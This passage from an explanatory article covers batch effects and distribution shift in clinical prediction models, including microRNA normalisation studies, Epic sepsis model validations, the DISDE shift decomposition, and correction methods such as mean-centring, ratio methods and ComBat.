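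Seo and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the test's apparent success from the effects of date, plate and source. Five of the comparison samples came from a commercial supplier, so the date may not be the only technical difference. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes several earlier clinical mass spectrometry studies with perfect confounding that reported high accuracy in training, after which scientists judged the data useless and abandoned them.

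### The same tumours measured twice

In most datasets nobody knows what the readings would have been without the batch effect. Li-Xuan Qin's group at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center solved this by measuring the same tumours twice. They used microarrays with 3,523 markers to measure microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes, in 96 endometrial and 96 ovarian cancers. The first time, one technician processed all 192 samples in a single run, with the two cancer types balanced across the slides. The second time, two technicians processed the samples in five batches, in the order the hospital had collected them.

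The group treats the first measurement of each tumour as its biology. The difference between the two measurements is the handling effect of the second array, meaning everything that the technician, date and batch added. Researchers can then add any array's handling effect to any tumour and build studies with any amount of confounding. The handling effects are real, but the method assumes that they simply add to the biology. The task is to tell endometrial from ovarian cancer, which is easier than most clinical questions, so the group halved the differences between the two cancers.

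Huang and Qin (2018), in *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*, trained classifiers on 128 tumours and tested them on the other 64. In the training data, they assigned 90% of one technician's arrays and 10% of the other's to endometrial cancers. The test data had no handling effects. To imitate larger differences between laboratories, they also amplified the handling effects, either by adding 0.5 to every marker on half the arrays or by rescaling each batch differently. The table gives the median share of test tumours misclassified over 100 runs, without normalisation and with median normalisation, which shifts each array so that all arrays have the same median.

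| Handling effects in the training data | PAM, not normalised | PAM, median normalisation | Lasso, not normalised | Lasso, median normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | – | 17.2% | – |
| As measured | 25.0% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 20.3% |
| Amplified by a constant shift | 48.4% | 20.3% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Amplified by a change of scale | 26.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% | 19.5% |

The ordinary handling effects raised PAM's error by about 5 percentage points, and the constant shift left the classifier no better than guessing. This is probably because PAM adds up evidence from many markers, so a small shift common to all of them accumulates, as it does in a linear score when every offset has the same sign. Median normalisation removes this kind of shift, so the error returned to 20.3%.

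The ordinary handling effects did not harm the lasso, and normalising the data made it perform slightly worse. Two other methods, quantile normalisation and variance stabilising normalisation, gave errors between 20.3% and 23.4% with either classifier. Huang and Qin left explaining the difference between PAM and the lasso to future work, but it would fit Soneson and colleagues' finding that the lasso picks fewer batch-related genes. Normalisation therefore helped only when the classifier had been relying on the handling effects.

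When handling effects were confounded with the outcome, the cross-validated error was lower than the test-set error under every form of normalisation. Huang and Qin suggest that normalisation compresses the variation within the training set, so the held-out parts resemble the rest more closely than new samples would. Using the same paired data, Qin, Huang and Begg (2016) had already found in *Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification* that normalisation can make the underestimate worse. When they balanced the arrays between the two cancers, cross-validation gave an unbiased estimate of the error. The clearest benefit of a balanced design is that it makes the internal estimate reliable even when the batch effects are unknown.

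Confounding affects predictions of survival in a similar way. Ni and Qin (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Transcriptomics Data Normalization for Survival Risk Prediction*, used the ovarian cancers and assigned the arrays in order of survival time, so that one technician's arrays went to the patients who lived longest without their cancer progressing. In one set of simulations where no marker was related to survival, the C-index on normalised test data was still slightly above 0.5 when the test data had the same confounding, and below 0.5, worse than guessing, when the confounding was reversed. For survival outcomes, *BatMan* (2022) proposes *stratification* as an alternative, in which a model compares patients only with others from the same batch.

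### Normalising the test data

The test data in these classification experiments were free of handling effects, unlike new samples in a clinic. In *Making External Validation Valid for Molecular Classifier Development*, Wu, Huang and Qin (2021) also added handling effects to the test data, with confounding in the opposite direction from the training data. They made the difference in handling effects between the two sets large, moderate or slight, trained PAM on quantile-normalised data, and compared six ways of treating the test data.

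| Treatment of the test data | Error, large difference | Error, moderate difference | Error, slight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 46.5% | 38.7% | 34.2% |
| Median, test set alone | 49.5% | 38.7% | 35.6% |
| Quantile, test set alone | 49.3% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
| Quantile, pooled with the training set | 37.5% | 32.0% | 28.8% |
| Frozen median | 28.4% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Frozen quantile | 28.3% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

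Normalising the test set alone usually did worse than leaving it as it was, and the one improvement was only half a percentage point. This makes the test arrays comparable with each other, but they need to be comparable with the training set. The frozen methods store the median or the distribution of the normalised training data and adjust the new arrays to match. They are a simple add-on correction with the training set as the reference batch. Their error rates were almost the same as on test data without handling effects, so they removed nearly all the harm these effects did on the test side.

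Balancing the training arrays between the two cancers added little further accuracy. When the training and test data differed slightly, it lowered the error from 27.0% to about 25% under frozen quantile normalisation and barely changed it under frozen median normalisation. A balanced design thus improved the estimate of accuracy more than accuracy itself, at least where normalisation could remove most of the handling effects.

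The choice of normalisation can decide whether a useful test passes validation. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the first 128 samples as the technicians had measured them, and tested it on the last 64. Its error was 39.1% when they quantile-normalised the test samples alone and 29.7% when they used frozen quantile normalisation. On the uniformly handled measurements of the same 64 tumours, the errors were 28.1% and 26.6%. They suspect that earlier studies have rejected useful classifiers for this reason.

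### What no correction can undo

When confounding is complete, the training data determine only the sum of the disease effect β and the batch effect Δ. Measuring more patients in March and more controls in April makes the sum more precise but does not separate the two effects. Any correction must therefore assume how the sum divides. Leaving the data alone amounts to assuming that Δ is 0 and keeps the whole batch effect. Equalising the two groups, as ComBat does without the group labels, amounts to assuming that β is 0 and removes the disease signal together with the batch effect. The same limit applies to frozen surrogate variable analysis, which Parker and colleagues also simulated under confounding.

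With partial confounding, a researcher can estimate β by comparing patients and controls within each month, but the estimate is less precise. Suppose a study has 64 patients and 64 controls, with 90% of the patients and 10% of the controls in March and the rest in April. The within-month comparison has 36% of the precision of a balanced design with the same 128 samples, which is equivalent to a balanced study of 46 samples. Most of the information that separates disease from batch comes from the few controls in March and the few patients in April. If the batch effect is more complicated than a constant offset, the estimate will also be biased.

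The missing information has to come from new measurements. In a European Alzheimer's study, the original gene-expression data from blood samples had an unexplained batch effect between patients and controls. In *A new ANMerge-based blood transcriptomic resource to support Alzheimer's disease research*, Ismail, Miller and colleagues (2025) remeasured stored RNA from the same cohort on a different platform. To check for hidden confounding, they trained a classifier on 75 randomly chosen features, recorded its AUC, and repeated this 10,000 times.

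A disease usually alters particular genes, while a batch effect can distort the measurements of most of them. Soneson and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which between 32% and 99.5% of the features in a dataset varied with batch. If random features distinguish patients from controls, a technical difference is a likely cause. The random sets of features reached an average AUC of 0.732 on the old data and 0.567 on the new data. Illness can also raise the AUC above 0.5 without a batch effect, because it can change the mix of cells in the blood and with it the activity of many genes. But both datasets came from the same cohort, so differences in blood cells are unlikely to account for most of the drop in AUC.

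## How much accuracy deployed predictors lose, and to which kind of shift

Predictors can lose accuracy when a hospital starts using them because its readings are shifted, its patients are sicker, it defines the disease differently or it orders tests differently. Adjusting the inputs can repair the loss only when the new hospital would record different values for the same patient, so batch correction would not have helped in most of the documented cases.

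### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used 3,807 images from Indiana University's network as an external test. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

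The cause was batch-outcome confounding. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

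Much of the apparent loss came from an inflated starting figure. Most of the sick patients in the combined test set were from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones were from NIH, so about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares had a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all these pairs right, and Zech and colleagues measured its AUC at 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this rule doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its 0.815 at Indiana was therefore no worse than its results at the hospitals whose data trained it.

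To test whether the confounding also hurt performance, the researchers built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia was equally common overall in all five, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
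| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network did worst in the internal test and best at Indiana, where it lost almost nothing without any correction. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. Even so, the pattern suggests that the remedy was the choice of training data. Making Indiana's images resemble the training images would have left the hospital cue in the network's weights.

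The sites also labelled images differently. The program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser criterion than the other two sites used. This is concept shift, which changing the images cannot correct.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

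Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At a threshold of 6 on its 100-point scale, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

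Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of the outcome, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health agencies and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently. Part of the gap between 0.76–0.83 and 0.63 therefore comes from the difference in definitions, and might have appeared even at the hospitals where Epic built the model.

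A second Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how the model's accuracy varied with the timing of its scores, using those it had already given to 77,000 adults in ordinary care. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

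The researchers think some inputs may encode doctors' suspicion of infection, since patients get cultures and antibiotics only after someone suspects one. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Antibiotic orders are recorded correctly, so there is no measurement error to remove, but they arrive too late to be useful. Using them also makes the model depend on clinical practice. If a second hospital gives antibiotics more freely, an order there is weaker evidence of sepsis, and subtracting a batch average from the column of orders would not correct for that.

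### Sicker patients

Researchers also tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine networked hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Across about 807,000 admissions, the AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The two hospitals where 12% of admissions involved sepsis had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, the sepsis rate was between 4.0% and 8.2% and had little relation to the AUC.

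A higher sepsis rate cannot lower the AUC by itself, because pure label shift doesn't affect how well the model ranks patients. A likelier explanation is that at the two worst hospitals the patients without sepsis were also very ill, with the abnormal vital signs and blood tests that usually point to sepsis. Such a population shift makes the task itself harder.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) simulates an ideal predictor that uses the exact probabilities in the new population. Its accuracy and AUC still changed as the population changed. When a model's AUC falls at a hospital with sicker patients, the best possible model for that hospital may also have a lower AUC, in which case neither correction nor retraining would close the whole gap.

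Another Epic tool, the End-of-Life Care Index, shows the same effect. It predicts which patients will die, and its AUC was 0.82 among 215,731 adults aged 65 or older but 0.73 among 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer. When almost everyone in a group is gravely ill, those who will die soon are harder to distinguish from the rest. At a threshold of 45, the index identified 23% of the deaths in the first group with a specificity of 98%, and 63% of the deaths in the second with a specificity of 70%.

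### Losses across Epic's tools

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 external studies of Epic's tools, published up to August 2025 and covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Tool | Epic's AUC | Pooled external AUC | Patients or encounters | Range across external tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 542,983 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 922,754 | 0.54–0.72 |
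| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 145,595 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 217,885 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 93,863 | 0.58–0.65 |

The losses range from 0.01 to 0.15. The Deterioration Index kept its accuracy on average, but its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 in one study of seven hospitals and was 0.63 in a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, so a hospital that adopts the tool can't assume it will get an AUC of 0.79.

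Patel and colleagues mention overfitting (a model fitting chance patterns in its training data), different populations, changes over time and different thresholds as possible causes of the losses, but they did not attribute the losses to particular shifts. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt some current models to their own data.

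### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that replaced the original regression with a large set of decision trees. Hospitals can fine-tune it by updating its parameters on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. Epic's own figure for the model's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86.

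| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 7.1% | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 |

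The new model roughly matched or exceeded Epic's figure at every site. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Every site had fine-tuned the new model, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from local data and how much from a better design.

Wong and colleagues link the remaining differences mainly to the patients. Sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital, and the two lowest AUCs came from the hospital systems that treat the most complex cases. A threshold of 30 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Each hospital system can solve that problem by choosing its own threshold, without changing the inputs.

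Clinical practice also determined which patients the model could score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. This rule excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory. Faster laboratory work could reduce these exclusions, but correction methods cannot supply missing blood counts.

The results may be somewhat inflated because staff saw the model's alerts, which could have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. A large effect of this kind is less likely because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the model. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90.

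How researchers count predictions can affect measured accuracy as much as where they test the model. In the table, each encounter counts once. When every score during the stay counts separately, the AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.72 at Michigan and from 0.90 to 0.76 at Emory, without any shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version, and some of that spread may come from differences in counting.

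### A sepsis model that kept its accuracy

Duke University trained the Sepsis Watch neural network on its own hospital's records from October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. They report no retraining and no correction of the inputs.

At Duke, SepsisWatch had an AUC of 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on patients from a later period. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports AUCs of 0.919, 0.906, 0.960 and 0.928 at four departments in Ohio. Two of them have no hospital attached, a setting quite unlike Duke's.

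It probably helped that the researchers reused an existing definition of sepsis based on vital signs, laboratory values and a blood culture order, which avoided the billing codes that had complicated the first Epic comparison. It probably also helped that they looked only at the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department, when sepsis is easier to predict. The AUC was higher in Ohio than on Duke's held-out patients, which suggests that the Ohio patients were easier to tell apart, as in the simulation with the ideal predictor.

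The model may also be picking up doctors' suspicions, because its inputs include the medications patients have received and the definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture. A high AUC also did not guarantee useful alerts. With thresholds set so that one alert in five was correct, the model found 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at the department with the AUC of 0.960.

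### Splitting a loss into parts

In all these cases the researchers inferred the cause from what they knew about the hospitals. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a way to estimate it from data. The method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), divides the rise in a model's error into a part due to a change in the distribution of the features and a part due to a change in the relation between features and outcome.

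Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the new one. *R*_P(*x*) is the model's average error on samples with features *x* under the training relation between features and outcome, and *R*_Q(*x*) is its average error on samples with the same features under the new relation. If the two differ for the same *x*, the relation has changed. But a comparison is possible only for feature values that occur in both datasets. The method therefore defines a shared distribution *S*, which is dense only where both datasets are dense:

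*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

Here *p*, *q* and *s* are the densities of the features under *P*, *Q* and *S*. Writing E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the rise in error is then a sum of three terms:

E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_P[*R*_P] = (E_S[*R*_P] − E_P[*R*_P]) + (E_S[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_P]) + (E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q])

The first term is large when the new data contain more of the kinds of samples that the model already predicted poorly in training. The middle term is the effect of a change in the relation between features and outcome, with the features held fixed. The last term is large when the model does badly on kinds of samples that were rare or absent in training.

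The calculation takes five steps:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled samples from the training distribution that it did not train on, and on labelled new samples.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the features alone whether a sample is old or new. Let π(*x*) be its estimated probability that the sample is new.
3. Give each old sample the weight π(*x*) and each new sample the weight 1 − π(*x*). Samples that could come from either dataset then count most. If the datasets differ in size, with a share α of all samples being new, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(*x*) + α(1 − π(*x*)).
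4. Take the weighted average error of the old samples, which estimates E_S[*R*_P], and that of the new samples, which estimates E_S[*R*_Q].
5. Subtract neighbouring values to get the three terms.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find. In the first case they trained on people in West Virginia, tested on people in Maryland and withheld everyone's level of education, which affects employment and differs between the two states.

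| Shift | More of the hard samples | Changed relation | Unfamiliar samples | What improved accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Adding education as a feature: 61% to 70% |
| Training only on people aged 25 or younger | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Training on samples from all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Training with too many people aged 25 or younger | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweighting the training data: 69% to 80% |

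The method attributed most of the loss to the right source each time, with a standard error of about one percentage point or less. The remedies differed by source, and none of them adjusted the new samples.

### Batch effects in the decomposition

The formula has no separate term for batch effects. In the earlier worked example, where an offset of 1 lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9%, it assigns 0.8 points of the loss to the first term, 11.7 to the changed relation and −2.2 to the last term. The disease is the same, but a reading of 1.5 now belongs to a patient whose true value is 0.5, so the share of patients with that reading who are sick falls from 73% to 27%. The method counts this as a changed relation between features and outcome, as it would if the hospital had changed its definition of the disease.

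Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of a changed relation. When the middle term is large, they suggest collecting new labelled data or different features, but subtracting the offset would completely repair the worked example without either. Someone who suspects a batch effect therefore needs additional evidence, such as the same samples measured under both conditions.

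The method's requirements also limit its use for batch effects. It needs known outcomes for enough of the new samples to evaluate the model, though not as many as retraining would take. It also needs the datasets to overlap. A classifier that can identify the hospital for 99.9% of X-rays would give almost every image a weight near zero, leaving almost nothing to compare. Finally, it works for errors that are averages over single samples, such as the share of wrong predictions, but not for the AUC, which is an average over pairs.

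When the raw features of the old and new data don't overlap, the method can use a summary of them, such as the features a neural network has learned. Cai and colleagues did this for satellite images, comparing an ordinary network with one trained to make old and new images indistinguishable in its learned features. In the ordinary network, different features accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and a changed relation between features and labels accounted for none. In the second network, different features accounted for only 1.7 points, but a changed relation accounted for 5.3, and the network was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one.

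*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where outcomes for the new data are missing or late. A change in the population and a fault in the system that produces the model's inputs can cause the same visible shift, so the method separates the two. It reproduces both changes on older data with known outcomes, then estimates how well the model is working now and how much accuracy repairing the inputs would recover. On real datasets, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. The faults were simulated, however, and real ones, which nobody has labelled in advance, may be harder to separate from a change in the population.

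## Aligning a group of new samples with the training set

If a new machine gives readings that are too high for every patient, a laboratory can estimate the excess from the new samples and subtract it. The simplest methods use only the average of each feature in the new batch. Others also use the spread, and ComBat pools information from thousands of features to make both estimates more stable.

### Mean-centring

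Mean-centring gives each feature the same average in every batch. If *x* is the reading of one gene in a new sample, *m*_new the gene's average in the new batch and *m*_train its average in the training set, the adjusted reading is

*x*′ = *x* − *m*_new + *m*_train

The usual version leaves out *m*_train and subtracts each batch's mean from its samples, including the training samples, so that every batch has a mean of zero. A researcher then fits the model to the centred training data. An existing model needs the version with *m*_train because its cut-offs are on the original scale.

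In the two-class example, healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients 2, so a balanced training set has a mean of 1, which is also the model's threshold. A new machine adds 1 to every score. If half of the new patients are sick, the new batch averages 2, and centring it on the training mean subtracts 1 from every score and restores accuracy from 73.9% to 84.1%. If the new batch had a different share of sick patients, that would also change its average, and centring would remove this real difference along with the machine's offset.

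### How many new samples it takes

The calculation above used the true average of the new batch, but a laboratory can only estimate it from the patients it has measured. In the example, the scores have a variance of 2, with 1 from variation within each group and 1 from the gap between the groups. The average of *n* scores therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of √(2/*n*). Centring on this estimate leaves the batch with a new offset of about this size, in a random direction.

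| New samples in the batch | Standard error of the estimated mean | Average accuracy after centring | Offset above which centring beats no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 79.3% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.32 |
| 70 | 0.17 | 83.8% | 0.17 |

Accuracy after centring is the same whatever the original offset. Without correction, accuracy was 73.9% for an offset of 1 and 81.2% for an offset of 0.5, so centring a batch of five improves accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. In this example, the break-even offset is almost equal to the standard error. With a single sample, the batch mean is the sample's own reading, so centring replaces every patient's reading with the training average and erases all the information.

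Measuring more genes doesn't reduce this error. For a linear score, centring every gene is the same as centring the score, because *w*·(*x* − *m*_new) = *w*·*x* − *w*·*m*_new. Every gene's average comes from the same five patients, so if three or four of them happen to be sick, the averages of all the disease-related genes will be too high.

Centring one batch shifts all its scores by the same amount, so their order does not change. But if a hospital compared patients from many batches of five, each with its own error, the AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.88.

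Batch size had a similar effect in real data. Hornung and colleagues adjusted test sets of 5, 20 and up to 70 samples in a cross-study experiment on predicting sex. Results with 20 samples hardly differed from those with up to 70. With five samples, the Matthews correlation was considerably lower, and often slightly lower than with no correction. The size of the training set had almost no influence on the benefit of correction, which fits the calculation above, since most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

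### Standardisation

Standardisation adjusts the spread as well as the level. With *s*_new and *s*_train for the gene's standard deviation in the new batch and in the training set, the adjusted reading is

*x*′ = *s*_train × (*x* − *m*_new) / *s*_new + *m*_train

Standardising corrects for a machine that stretches its whole scale, but it does not recover signal hidden by extra noise. In the earlier example with δ = 2, it multiplies every distance from the mean by 0.63. This preserves the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.76 and accuracy at 69.1%. The model does become less overconfident, with log-odds that are 2.5 times too large instead of four times. In a score made of several genes, standardising can do more, because it reduces the influence of the genes that became noisier.

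The drawback of scaling is that it requires estimating each gene's standard deviation as well as its mean. For a normally distributed gene, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with 5 samples, 16% with 20 and 9% with 70.

In Hornung and colleagues' experiment, standardisation was often among the best methods, but it performed very badly with nearest neighbours and with partial least squares, which compresses the genes into a few combined scores. In *baaddon*, a manual page for the group's correction software, Hornung advises against standardisation between studies. It probably did badly with these two methods because it also gives every gene in the training set the same spread. A few genes, many of them on the Y chromosome, carry most of the information about sex. On the original scale they stand out because they vary so much between men and women. After standardisation,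 each counts no more than any of the thousands of genes that vary only by chance, so they have little effect on distances measured over all genes.

### Ratio-A and ratio-G

Some machines multiply the readings by a factor instead of adding to them. Ratio-A divides each reading by the gene's arithmetic mean in the batch. Ratio-G divides by the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* readings. If a machine doubles every reading of a gene in the batch, it doubles both means too, so the factor cancels.

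Dividing each reading by the group's mean does not remove a constant amount added to every reading. For example, readings of 50 and 150 have a mean of 100 and give ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. If a new machine adds 100 to both, the mean becomes 200 and the ratios become 0.75 and 1.25, so the patients look more alike than they are.

Ratio-G on raw readings is mean-centring on the log scale, because dividing a reading by the geometric mean subtracts the average logarithm from the reading's logarithm. The two ratio methods differ mainly in how they respond to extreme values. For readings of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 160, the arithmetic mean is 40 and the geometric mean about 17. However, a single reading of zero makes the geometric mean zero and the ratio undefined, which is a practical problem for sequencing counts.

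Researchers disagree on whether ratio methods are better than other adjustments. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* reports that Luo, Schumacher and colleagues, in *A comparison of batch effect removal methods for enhancement of prediction performance*, found that a ratio method gave the best predictions of clinical outcomes across batches. Hornung and colleagues found no such advantage. Their test sets came from different studies, while Luo and colleagues used batches from within one study, and such batches usually share a laboratory or staff.

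A newer kind of ratio divides each reading by that of a reference material, a stable sample that the laboratory measures in every batch. *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* describes four such RNA samples. When the researchers pooled uncorrected data from many batches, the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares differences between the four samples with differences between repeat measurements, was below 5. Dividing each gene's reading by its reading in one of the four samples raised the signal-to-noise ratio to about 20. The signal-to-noise ratio does not measure how well a model predicts an outcome.

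The ratio's denominator comes from the reference material, so it does not depend on which patients are in the batch. Measuring the same material in March and April also shows the technical difference between the months, which a confounded study cannot measure from its patient samples alone. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* reports that the method worked well both when batch and biological group were balanced and when they were confounded. In an earlier simulation, every method, including ratios, performed worse under strong confounding. The paper suggests that the assumptions behind the simulated data may explain the conflict.

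### How ComBat works

ComBat is designed for small batches. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, a summary of the 2007 paper that introduced it, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most microarray studies had far fewer. ComBat estimates an offset and a spread for each gene in each batch, then pulls each gene's estimates towards the values typical of that batch.

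The model is the one given earlier, *Y* = α + *X*β + γ + δε . The method begins by standardising each gene over all batches together:

*Z* = (*Y* − α̂ − *X*β̂) / σ̂

The hats mark estimates. α̂ is the gene's overall level, *X*β̂ is the part that the known condition explains, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of what remains. Standardizing puts all genes on one scale, so an offset of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for a very active gene and a barely active one alike. For each gene, the mean of *Z* in a batch, γ̂, is a raw estimate of the batch's offset, and the variance of *Z* is a raw estimate of δ².

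The next step is shrinkage. ComBat treats the offsets of all the genes in one batch as draws from a normal distribution with mean γ̄ and variance τ², which it estimates from the raw offsets. For a batch of *n* samples, the shrunken offset is

γ′ = (*n*τ²γ̂ + δ′²γ̄) / (*n*τ² + δ′²)

This is a weighted average of the gene's own estimate and the batch's typical offset. The gene's own estimate gets more weight when the batch has many samples, when offsets differ a lot between genes, or when the gene has little noise. The variances get similar treatment, with an inverse gamma distribution (a common choice for quantities that must be positive) in place of the normal one:

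δ′² = (θ + ½ Σ(*Z* − γ′)²) / (λ + *n*/2 − 1)

The sum runs over the batch's samples. If *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of the raw variance estimates across genes, then λ = (2*s*² + *m*²)/*s*² and θ = (*ms*² + *m*³)/*s*², as in Epigene Labs' *Source code for pycombat*, a Python version of the method. The formulas for γ′ and δ′ depend on each other, so the software recalculates them in turn until they stop changing.

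Finally, ComBat removes the batch effects and returns to the original scale:

*Y*′ = (σ̂/δ′) × (*Z* − γ′) + α̂ + *X*β̂

Suppose a batch has five samples, and its raw offsets have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 across genes. One gene has a raw offset of 1.6 and a noise variance of 1. The formula gives γ′ = (5 × 0.25 × 1.6 + 1) / (5 × 0.25 + 1) = 1.33, so ComBat subtracts 1.33 instead of 1.6. With 70 samples and the other values unchanged, it would subtract 1.57.

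ComBat shrinks less than it ideally should in small batches because it estimates τ² from the spread of the raw offsets, which includes their sampling error. In the example, sampling error alone produces a variance of 1/5 = 0.2, so the true offsets vary by only 0.05. With τ² = 0.05, the formula gives 1.12. Because sampling error always inflates τ², ComBat rarely moves an offset much more than halfway towards the batch's typical value. Shrinkage also cannot correct errors that many genes share because they come from the same few patients.

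Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, compared six correction programs and ranked ComBat first on most measures of the quality of the corrected expression data. For prediction, however, Hornung and colleagues found no clear ranking between ComBat, mean-centring and the two ratio methods. The lack of a clear ranking is plausible for test sets of 20 or more, where the raw estimates are already fairly precise and shrinkage changes little.

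### When to leave the spread alone

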